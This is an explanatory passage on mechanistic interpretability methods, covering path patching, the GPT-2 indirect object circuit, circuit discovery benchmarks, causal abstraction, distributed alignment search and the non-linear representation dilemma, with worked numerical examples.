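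Freezing the heads in step 2 blocks every route from h to r that passes through a third head. Routes through the residual stream and the MLP layers stay open, so "direct" here means "not through another attention head". Only r receives the change in step 4, which excludes routes from h that bypass r.

For example, suppose that in an invented network, h is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the rest of the network computes p = 3h, r = 2h + p and a score of r + 4h.

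| What receives the corrupted value of h | p | r | Score | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 5 | 9 | – |
| Everything (activation patching) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Only r | 3 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Only p | 0 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Only the score | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The last three effects add up to 9 because this network is linear. In a transformer they usually don't add up exactly.

Path patching can separately target each of an attention head's three kinds of input: queries, keys and values. The match between the query at the position where the head writes and the keys at the positions it can draw on determines how much the head attends to each of those positions. The values determine what information it copies from them.

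### The indirect object circuit

In 2022, Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model is very small by present standards, but researchers still use the circuit as a reference case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task, partly because the answer is a single token and there are earlier findings to compare with.

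The researchers generated prompts from 15 templates, with the first two names in either order. Over 100,000 prompts, the logit of the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than the logit of the repeated name, and it was higher in 99.3 per cent of prompts. The corrupted prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names.

The table lists the 26 heads in the circuit. The first number in each label is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from 0.

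| Group | Heads | Active at | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that the token before "went" was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal where it is |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Attend to "went", using the record left there, and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Read these signals at the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
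| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Mostly copy names when the name movers are missing |

The researchers worked backwards from the output, first measuring each head's direct effect on the logits. This identified the name movers and the negative name movers. To check that the name movers copy names in general, they calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the top five tokens by logit more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

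Next they looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, and found the S-inhibition heads ("S" is for the subject, here John). These heads could be signalling either the name to avoid or the position to avoid. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the heads' activations with activations from sentences in which the name, the position or both differed. The table shows the resulting logit differences.

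| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From unrelated names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.54, while reversing the name signal lowers it by only 1.78. Reversing both lowers it by 6.71, slightly more than the sum of the separate effects (6.32), so the two signals interact little.

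The researchers then traced the S-inhibition heads' values back to two duplicate token heads and two induction heads. Changing the position signal in these earlier heads had at least 88 per cent of the effect of changing it in the S-inhibition heads. Changing only the name had less than 8 per cent of that effect, so these heads mainly supply the position. The researchers found the previous token heads by path patching into the induction heads' keys. They found heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, whose attention patterns are less clear, by patching the S-inhibition heads' keys.

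Finally, to check for missing heads, the researchers knocked out all three name movers. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. With the name movers still knocked out, the researchers repeated the path patching and added eight backup heads, using a cut-off they call arbitrary.

If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred "John" 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the added sentence was about John. The prediction was correct, though the researchers concede that someone could have made it without knowing the circuit.

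The 26 heads can't do the task alone. The tests of the circuit left all the MLP layers intact, and when the researchers knocked out every MLP layer after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit against three criteria. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when the circuit C is intact and every other head's activation is replaced by its average over the prompts with three unrelated names. M is the full model, K is a set of heads, and C∖K is the circuit without those heads.

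- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C.
- Minimality: for every head v in C, there is a set K of other heads in C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The circuit's faithfulness score was 0.46, which is 13 per cent of 3.56, so it is usually described as achieving 87 per cent of the model's performance. But a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative name movers, the backups and the three less clear heads, scored 0.1. Because a lower score means a closer match to the full model, anyone who relied on faithfulness alone would prefer the simpler circuit.

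Testing for completeness can reveal what the simpler circuit leaves out. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to do the task. One of them alone is perfectly faithful. But if we remove its heads from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left, while the model still works because it has the other circuit.

The 26-head circuit behaved much like the model for random subsets and for whole groups of heads, but the simpler circuit did not. However, a search that added heads to K one at a time, choosing those that widened the gap, found a subset with a gap of 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. The 26-head circuit is therefore not complete. Finding no such gap wouldn't have proved completeness, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

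Whether the circuit is minimal depends on how large a change removing each head must cause. With the other three S-inhibition heads gone, removing head 8.10 lowers the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24, a drop equal to 22 per cent of the full model's 3.56. For two backup heads, the reported change is from 0.45 to 0.41, or about 1 per cent. All 26 heads pass at a threshold of 1 per cent, but five of the backup heads would fail at 5 per cent.

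### Automated discovery

In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search with a method called ACDC. It treats the network as a graph with an edge from each component to every later component that reads its output. Working backwards from the output, it replaces the value passed along each edge with the corrupted value. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, it permanently removes that edge. The result can depend on the order of the tests, because if either of two edges is enough to preserve the predictions, ACDC removes the one it tests first and keeps the other.

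Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster because it applies the attribution patching described earlier to edges. For an edge from u to v, it multiplies the change in u's output by the gradient of the metric with respect to v's input. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

In the earlier example, the metric is the square of the stream, component M adds 1 and everything else adds 3. The slope is 2 at the corrupted end and 10 at the clean end, and it averages 6 over the interval. Multiplying this average by each contribution gives estimated effects of 6 for M and 18 for the rest. The estimate for M is halfway between its PIE of 3 and its NIE of 9, and the two estimates add up to the total effect of 24.

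Other methods learn a mask. They attach a number between 0 and 1 to each edge and train these numbers to preserve the model's output while keeping as few edges as possible.

One way to judge such methods is to see whether they recover circuits that researchers found by hand, as *IBCircuit* (2026) does for the indirect object task. But a method that scores badly on this test can still find a faithful circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compares six methods on GPT-2 small, and the table shows four of them.

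| Method | Faithfulness | Share of the known heads recovered | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.88 | 0.60 | 66 |
| EAP-GP, a variant of EAP | 0.22 | 0.67 | 140 |
| ACDC | 0.04 | 0.13 | 3,322 |
| CDT | 1.00 | 0.00 | 25 |

CDT's circuit is perfectly faithful although none of its top heads is in the known circuit, while the method that recovers the most known heads has low faithfulness. These figures come from a single random seed and one choice of settings, so they are weak evidence about which method is best. They do show that agreement with a known circuit and faithfulness are different things. (More than one circuit may fit a behaviour equally well.)

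### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) set up a common test for these methods in *MIB*. It uses four language models with up to 8 billion weights, and its tasks include indirect objects, arithmetic and school science questions. It measures faithfulness as a ratio:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit that behaves like the full network scores 1.

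Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the network's edges. The benchmark then plots f against k, the share of edges in the circuit, and computes two areas:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio, CPR = ∫ f dk, rewards circuits with a high logit difference.
- The integrated circuit–model distance, CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk, penalises any departure from the full model, so 0 is best.

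The table shows CMD for three combinations of task and model. The last column is for a network that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit, and gives the probability that a method ranks an edge in this circuit above an edge outside it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
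| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.74 |

Exact patching does surprisingly badly in two columns. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they had to use fewer examples for it. Exact patching also measures the effect of each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of ablating thousands of edges together.

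A low CMD does not imply a small circuit. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with 5 per cent of the edges and everything with 10 per cent, its CMD would be only about 0.07. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges in Conmy's version of the graph, so 5 per cent is about 1,600 edges, far more than a person could easily follow.

CPR has a different weakness. A circuit can score higher than a perfect copy of the model, which would score about 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 3.20 for EAP-IG on indirect objects in Gemma-2. Its circuits must therefore have an average logit difference far above the model's own, which would happen if they left out components that work against the answer. EAP-IG's CMD for the same model and task is 0.04, so that score must come from different circuits. Presumably the CPR circuits favour edges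 with positive effects, while the CMD circuits include edges with strong effects of either sign.

The shared task compared eight new methods from three teams. The best CPR scores mostly came from averaging the results of several existing methods. One team achieved especially low CMD scores, partly by resampling the prompts and discarding edges whose effects changed sign. But no method was best in every setting, and on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, this team's CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for EAP.

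Comparisons from 2026 haven't settled how the methods rank. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), RelP has the best CMD on three of five tasks for Llama-3.1 and the second best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports results comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG. In *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), the average CMD over 12 combinations of model and task is about 0.24 for the new method and 0.92 for MAttr. MAttr has the higher CPR, but mostly because its circuits produce a larger logit difference than the full model does.

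### Attribution graphs

Heads and MLP layers often do several things at once, so a circuit made of them can be hard to interpret. Two 2025 Anthropic papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, use features instead. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder to substitute for the model's MLP layers. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning.

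To explain the response to one prompt, the researchers freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original model and add error terms that make up for what the transcoder gets wrong. The substitute then reproduces the original output exactly for this prompt, and each feature's direct effect on another is linear. The researchers remove the weakest effects and show the rest as arrows in an attribution graph.

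For a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to "Austin". This path is a hypothesis about the original model, because the substitute could reach the same output in a different way. The researchers therefore tested it by replacing the Texas features in the original model with features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento", as the graph predicted.

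Without the error terms, the substitute gave the same next token as the original only about half the time. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph also doesn't explain why a head attended where it did. Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An intervention that has the predicted effect supports only the part of the graph it tests, and only for prompts like the one used.

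### How the score depends on the ablation

Two researchers can test the same circuit and get very different scores. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices that define a test in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*:

- how finely to divide the network, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths
- what value to put in place of the original activation
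- whether to ablate at every token or only at some
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

In a comparison of seven well-known studies, no two matched on all six choices. The indirect object circuit is a claim about edges, but the original test ablated whole components. Such a test leaves all of a head's edges intact even if only one of them is in the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits had an accuracy of 0.51 to 0.99 when every outgoing edge of an included component stayed intact, and 0.12 to 0.62 when only the selected edges did.

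Restoring a circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run differs from corrupting everything else in a clean run. Miller and colleagues point out that the restored components can send clean information along edges outside the circuit. Corrupting all of those edges prevents this.

One can also ablate the circuit itself and see whether the behaviour disappears, as *S^3martCirc* (2026) does. On the indirect object task in a Llama model, removing the 35 components it selected lowered accuracy by 69 per cent, while removing about 48 components chosen by another method lowered it by less than 6 per cent. This shows that the behaviour depends on something in the selected set, but not that the set is enough to produce it. A component that nearly every task depends on would also pass this test.

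The choice of replacement values also helps define the task. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three unrelated names because an average over ordinary prompts would have preserved the information that a name is repeated. In the MIB results for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, EAP's CMD is 0.03 when EAP finds the circuit using the same kind of replacement as the test, and 0.29 when it uses averages.

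### How the circuit depends on the prompts

A study tests only a sample of the relevant prompts, so the circuit it finds is an estimate. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) develop this view in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, where they define a component's importance as its average effect over all relevant pairs of prompts. Researchers estimate this average from a limited number of pairs, then keep the components that score highest.

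When a cut-off decides which edges belong to a circuit, a small error in an edge's estimated effect can change the result. Suppose an edge's true average effect is 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.05. If the cut-off is also 0.10, the edge will appear in about half of such studies.

Méloux and colleagues measured the problem by resampling the prompts 100 times and repeating the whole search each time. They compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 60 have an index of 60/140, or 0.43. The tests covered three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

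The results were substantially unstable at every stage. Even exact effects varied widely from prompt to prompt, gradient estimates added further error, and the resulting circuits changed under nearly every variation tested, including rephrased prompts and different ways of averaging. A circuit from a single run is therefore weak evidence that each of its edges matters, though the evidence may be good for edges that reappear in most runs.

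### Statistical tests and guarantees

Claudia Shi and colleagues turned the criteria for circuits into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). To pass the strict tests, a circuit must perform as well as the full model, the rest of the network must retain no information about the behaviour, and every edge must be necessary. To pass the more lenient tests, a circuit must preserve the behaviour better than random circuits do, and removing it must do more damage than removing random ones. Circuits that researchers had built into artificial networks passed the strict tests, while circuits discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

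Beating random circuits is easy, since a random selection of edges usually recovers almost nothing. Méloux and colleagues note that the tests also take the circuit as given, so they can't show whether a new sample of prompts would have led to the same circuit.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* provides a guarantee about a circuit's average score. The researcher first specifies a population of prompts and a population of interventions, and a score between 0 and 1. For n random tests, with n fixed in advance, the true average lies within

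√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the observed one with probability at least 1 − δ. With 2,000 tests and δ = 0.05, this is 0.030. The formula no longer applies if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. A simple interval that allows for this has a margin of 0.070. Another method, which takes advantage of scores that vary little, reduces the margin to about 0.005.

The method has been applied to indirect object circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Restoring these heads in corrupted runs recovered between 95.9 and 97.2 per cent of the clean behaviour on average. For the largest circuit, 357 tests were enough to certify a recovery of at least 95 per cent.

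Since each test restored the same heads in the same way, the guarantee extends to new prompts of the same kind, but not to other types of ablation. It also doesn't show that the circuit is complete, since the three name movers alone were certified at 95 per cent. They passed because their clean activations already contain the results of the earlier heads. The score counts any recovery above 100 per cent as exactly 100, so it can't reveal overshoot.

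A second experiment shows how much the result of a test can depend on which interventions are used. The researchers reduced a classifier of handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. In both the original and the reduced network, they then replaced some of the retained neurons' activations with those from another image. The two networks agreed 99 per cent of the time when each retained neuron's activation had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced, but only 69 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent.

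The guarantee holds for a circuit chosen in advance. If a researcher tests 20 circuits and reports the best one, they can correct for the selection by dividing δ by 20, which widens the interval.

### What to report about a circuit

For others to judge a circuit, its discoverers need to state:

- the behaviour, the metric, the prompts and the source of the replacement values
- every component, edge and token position in the circuit, and any parts of the network that stayed intact in all the tests, such as the MLP layers
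- which of the six ablation choices they made, and how the score changes under reasonable alternatives
- the scores of the full model, the fully ablated model, the circuit and random circuits of the same size, without clipping
- the largest gap they found when testing completeness, and how they searched for it
- how often each edge reappears when they resample the prompts and repeat the search
- how many circuits they tried, and a confidence interval for the final score on prompts they didn't use to choose the circuit

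## Testing which algorithm a network carries out

Finding a circuit shows which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, but not what those parts compute. We may know that three neurons are enough to add some numbers without knowing whether one of them holds a running total. To find out, researchers write down a simple algorithm that might explain the behaviour and match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network. They then check whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. If it always does, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

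### Swapping a partial sum

The Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a network that adds three numbers using three neurons, L1, L2 and L3. One algorithm for this task computes S, the sum of the first two numbers, and then adds the third. The hypothesis is that L3 holds S.

An interchange intervention is activation patching in which we use the algorithm to predict the exact output after the patch. We take an activation from the network's run on one input, the source, and patch it into the run on another input, the base. For example, the base could be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6).

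1. Run the algorithm on the base. S is 3 and the output is 6.
2. Run the algorithm on the source. S is 9 and the output is 15.
3. Run the algorithm on the base again, but set S to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Run the network on both inputs, copy L3 from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish. If L3 holds S, the output changes from 6 to 12.

An output of 12 is not enough to confirm the hypothesis, however, because each number in this source is 3 higher than the corresponding number in the base. Replacing the sum of any two base numbers with the matching source sum therefore adds 6 to the output. The last column below uses the Stanford AI Lab's base, (1, 3, 5), with the same source. The table assumes that the other neurons supply whatever L3 doesn't hold.

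| What L3 holds | Output with base (1, 2, 3) | Output with base (1, 3, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| First number + second number | 12 | 14 |
| First number + third number | 12 | 13 |
| Second number + third number | 12 | 12 |
| First number only | 9 | 12 |
| All three numbers added together | 15 | 15 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 9 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the network's output after the swap equals the algorithm's output after the matching swap. Suppose the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9. If L3 holds S, the IIA is 100 per cent. If L3 holds only the first number, the two outputs match only when the base and the source have the same second number, so the IIA is 10 per cent. If L3 holds the sum of the second and third numbers, the IIA is about 7 per cent.

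A network can do its task perfectly and still have a low IIA for a particular algorithm, because it may reach the right answers in a different way. A high IIA is weaker evidence that the network uses the algorithm when there are few possible outputs. If the only possible outputs are yes and no, guessing gives an IIA of about 50 per cent.

### What counts as a match

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a general theory that covers this test and many others, including path patching and concept erasure. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. A translation τ turns states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and a translation ω turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The two match if, for every intervention i that we want to consider,

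τ(result of running L with i) = result of running H with ω(i)

In other words, we get the same answer whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate and then intervene on the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition doesn't specify where in the network each variable is. A constructive abstraction also requires each variable to have its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups. Some neurons may belong to no group.

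A small network adapted from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) shows how a group of neurons can represent one variable. The input is four bits. The algorithm computes B1, which is 1 if the first two bits are equal, and B2, which is 1 if the last two are equal. It outputs 1 if B1 and B2 are equal. In the network, two neurons compute max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1), where x1 and x2 are the first two bits. If x1 and x2 are equal, both neurons are 0, and otherwise one of them is 1. So B1 is 1 exactly when the two neurons have the same value, although neither neuron alone determines B1.

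The choice of variables can also change which algorithm a system appears to carry out. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second algorithm for the same task. It computes D1, which is 1 if the first two bits are equal, and separately computes the answer, D2, from all four bits. It then outputs D2, so D1 has no effect on the output. We can also describe this system with two new variables, B1, which equals D1, and B2, which is 1 if D1 and D2 are equal. The output is then 1 exactly when B1 and B2 are equal, as in the original algorithm. Changing B1 while holding B2 fixed changes the output, but only because doing so requires changing D2 as well.

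Philosophers have a similar worry about what it means for a physical system to carry out a computation. If any mapping between physical states and computational states is acceptable, almost any object carries out almost any computation. Because of such "triviality arguments", many philosophers concluded that only some mappings should count.

### Learning where a variable is stored

A single neuron may represent S in the adding network, but trained networks often spread a variable across many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger's group introduced, therefore looks for directions in the activation instead of single neurons. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses DAS to study how a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts.

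Suppose a variable takes up k directions. Let R be a matrix whose k columns are vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another. The intervention replaces the base activation with

h′ = h(base) + R Rᵀ [h(source) − h(base)]

which copies the part of the source activation that lies along these directions and leaves the rest of the base activation as it was. To find R, a researcher takes these steps:

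1. Choose a variable in the algorithm, a layer and token position in the network, and a value for k.
2. For many pairs of inputs, compute the algorithm's output after swapping the variable.
3. Start with random directions, carry out the swap in the network, and adjust R by gradient descent so that the network becomes more likely to give the algorithm's output. The network's own weights stay fixed.
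4. Measure the IIA on new pairs.

For example, suppose an adding network's activation consists of two neurons and equals S × (0.6, 0.8) + (third number) × (−0.8, 0.6). The output is −0.2 times the first neuron plus 1.4 times the second, which equals S plus the third number. The table again uses the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6).

| What we copy from the source | Activation after the swap | Output |
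|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−0.6, 4.2) | 6 |
| The first neuron | (0.6, 4.2) | 5.76 |
| The second neuron | (−0.6, 10.8) | 15.24 |
| The value along (0.6, 0.8) | (3.0, 9.0) | 12 |

Copying the value along the right direction gives 12, but swapping any single neuron does not. DAS searches for the direction along which a swap changes the output as the algorithm predicts, whereas a probe searches for the direction from which S can best be read.

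### Causal scrubbing

A hypothesis about an algorithm also implies that many changes to the network's activations won't affect its behaviour. Causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022, tests this. It replaces activations with ones from randomly chosen inputs wherever this should make no difference if the hypothesis is true, and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

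Suppose the hypothesis is that L3 holds the sum of the first two numbers, L1 holds the third number and L2 is irrelevant. To scrub the run on (1, 2, 3), we replace

- L3 with its value on a random input whose first two numbers also add up to 3, such as (3, 0, 8)
- L1 with its value on a random input whose third number is also 3, such as (7, 1, 3)
- L2 with its value on any random input.

The output should still be 6. But suppose L3 really holds only the first number and L2 holds the second. If the replacement for L2 comes from (5, 5, 5), the output is 3 + 5 + 3 = 11, and the hypothesis fails. In a deeper network, the researcher applies the same rule to the inputs of each replaced activation, then to the inputs of those inputs, and so on back to the first layer.

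The usual score compares the scrubbed network with the original and with a fully randomised one, and a score of 1 means the behaviour survived completely. Causal scrubbing can expose a hypothesis that leaves out something important, but not one that includes unnecessary distinctions. If we hypothesise that L3 depends on the first two numbers separately, when only their sum matters, we may replace its value only with values from inputs that have the same first two numbers, so the output stays at 6 and the hypothesis passes. If we hypothesise that every detail of the input matters, we can't replace anything and the score is always perfect.

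### The non-linear representation dilemma

DAS considers only straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without the restriction. It uses an alignment map φ, which turns an activation into a new list of numbers without losing any information. The researcher swaps some of these numbers between two runs, then turns the result back into an activation with the inverse map, φ⁻¹. In DAS, φ is essentially a rotation.

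They proved that if φ can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could put them in a numbered list. This is true of all finite texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations can produce each possible output.
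- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable in the algorithm its own neuron, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network does the task correctly.

These assumptions are fairly weak. For instance, Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second, if we ignore numerical rounding.

The proof depends on how freely we can choose what φ⁻¹ does after a swap. Different inputs produce different activations, so one of the new numbers can hold S while the others hold a complete record of the input. If the base is (1, 2, 3), swapping in S = 9 gives a list that combines 9 with a record of (1, 2, 3). No ordinary run produces this list, so we can design φ⁻¹ to turn it into any unused activation, including one that makes the network output 12. We can do the same for every other combination. In effect, the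 map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to turn the resulting activation into an output.

This shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. To test this, the researchers trained neural networks to serve as φ. One of their tasks was the four-bit task above with each bit replaced by a list of four numbers, which a small network learned to do with over 99 per cent accuracy. With rotations, the IIA for the algorithm that computes both equalities fell substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the intermediate results are no longer there. With a complex non-linear map, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. But the most complex map also achieved an IIA of over 80 per cent on a network with random weights, which had never learned the task.

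They also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights on the indirect object task. The algorithm's only intermediate variable records which of the two names the sentence repeats first. Only the two largest models learned the task, but non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100 per cent on models of every size with random weights. The 410-million-weight model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers gave a nearly perfect IIA from the start of training, while the IIA of a rotation rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

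The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, so it doesn't cover the results for random models. Those results suggest that the map itself learned the task from the training pairs. However, for an algorithm that stores the first item itself, the IIA stayed around 50 per cent with every type of map, probably because even the non-linear map wasn't powerful enough.

If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that a network stores in another form. Language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, which is some evidence that such variables exist. But if researchers allow powerful non-linear maps, they may find the algorithm in a network that doesn't carry it out.

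### Restricting the map and testing it on new cases

One response is to keep the map linear unless there is a specific reason to think the variable is stored another way. Sutter and colleagues recommend this for variables that probably have a linear representation. They also report that the IIA of linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

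Another response is to require the map to work on inputs that differ from its training data. The map in the proof is like a table of answers, so it would be useless for inputs outside the table. In the indirect object experiments, a map trained on one set of names had a low IIA on sentences with other names. This test seems well suited to exposing a map that has memorised answers. An ordinary test set is not strict enough, because the maps for random models also worked on new sentences with familiar names. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise argue that generalisation and prediction are the most useful context for studying which mappings to allow.

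*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more specific way that linear maps can also mislead. Suppose that one number in an activation is −1 if the subject of a sentence is a man and 1 if it is a woman, and that no later layer uses this number. The model continues with "are" if a second number is positive and with "is" otherwise. The second number is −0.5 for both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", so the model continues both with "is".

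The diagonal direction mixes the two numbers equally. Copying the value along it from the woman's sentence to the man's changes the man's activation from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), so the model now continues with "are". The model ordinarily ignores the first number, which encodes gender, but this result makes it look as though the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural. This happens because the value along the diagonal depends on gender, and copying it also changes the second number, which the model uses to choose the verb.

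The researchers found such a feature in Pythia-1b by training a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They also proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the two kinds of input clearly enough and another direction controls the output. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

The model's ordinary outputs are enough to rule out the hypothesis that gender determines the verb's number in English. Addition is harder to test, because a false hypothesis can agree with everything the model ordinarily outputs. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy, plausibly by carrying a one when the final digits add up to more than 9. If it does, copying the carry from 18 + 11, where it is 0, into the base 27 + 64 should lower the answer from 91 to 81.

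Unlike rotations, the slightly more flexible map could reliably make the model behave in this way. When the researchers removed the two dimensions that this map used, accuracy on ordinary sums fell only to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent when they removed two random dimensions. The model therefore seems to rely very little on these dimensions for addition, although other components may have compensated for the loss. The researchers could also use the information about carrying to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense in an algorithm for addition.

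These experiments suggest several controls for any learned map. A researcher can train the same kind of map on a network with random weights, or try to match the trained network to an algorithm it certainly doesn't use. If either control gets a high IIA, a high IIA for the real hypothesis is weak evidence for it. The researcher can also test the map on new names or larger numbers to see whether it has memorised its training data, and remove the learned directions to see whether the network ordinarily depends on them.

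### Several explanations of one network

More than one explanation may meet the same standard of evidence. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine it uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense, using networks small enough to search exhaustively or nearly so.

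One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. There are several algorithms for XOR. For example, one can check that A or B is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check whether A is 1 without B or B is 1 without A. The researchers looked for explanations in two ways:

- They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed every consistent way to interpret its neurons as logic gates.
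- They took two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that matched their variables with an IIA of 100 per cent.

They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations each, and 159 perfect matches for the algorithms, with at least one for each. So neither the circuit, nor its interpretation, nor the algorithm, nor its location was unique.

A single neuron can have several interpretations because its activation takes more than two values. Suppose a neuron computes A + B, which can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if we count both 1 and 2 as "true", and an AND gate if we count only 2 as "true".

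The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four gates did not clearly reduce it further. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

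The circuit counts are partly due to a lenient test. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, and adding a connection that doesn't change a circuit's answers creates another circuit that is counted separately. But the leniency can't explain all of the results, because the matches for algorithms passed an interchange test perfectly. It is unclear how far these results apply to language models, which have many more components that could support alternative explanations but also use them for many more tasks.

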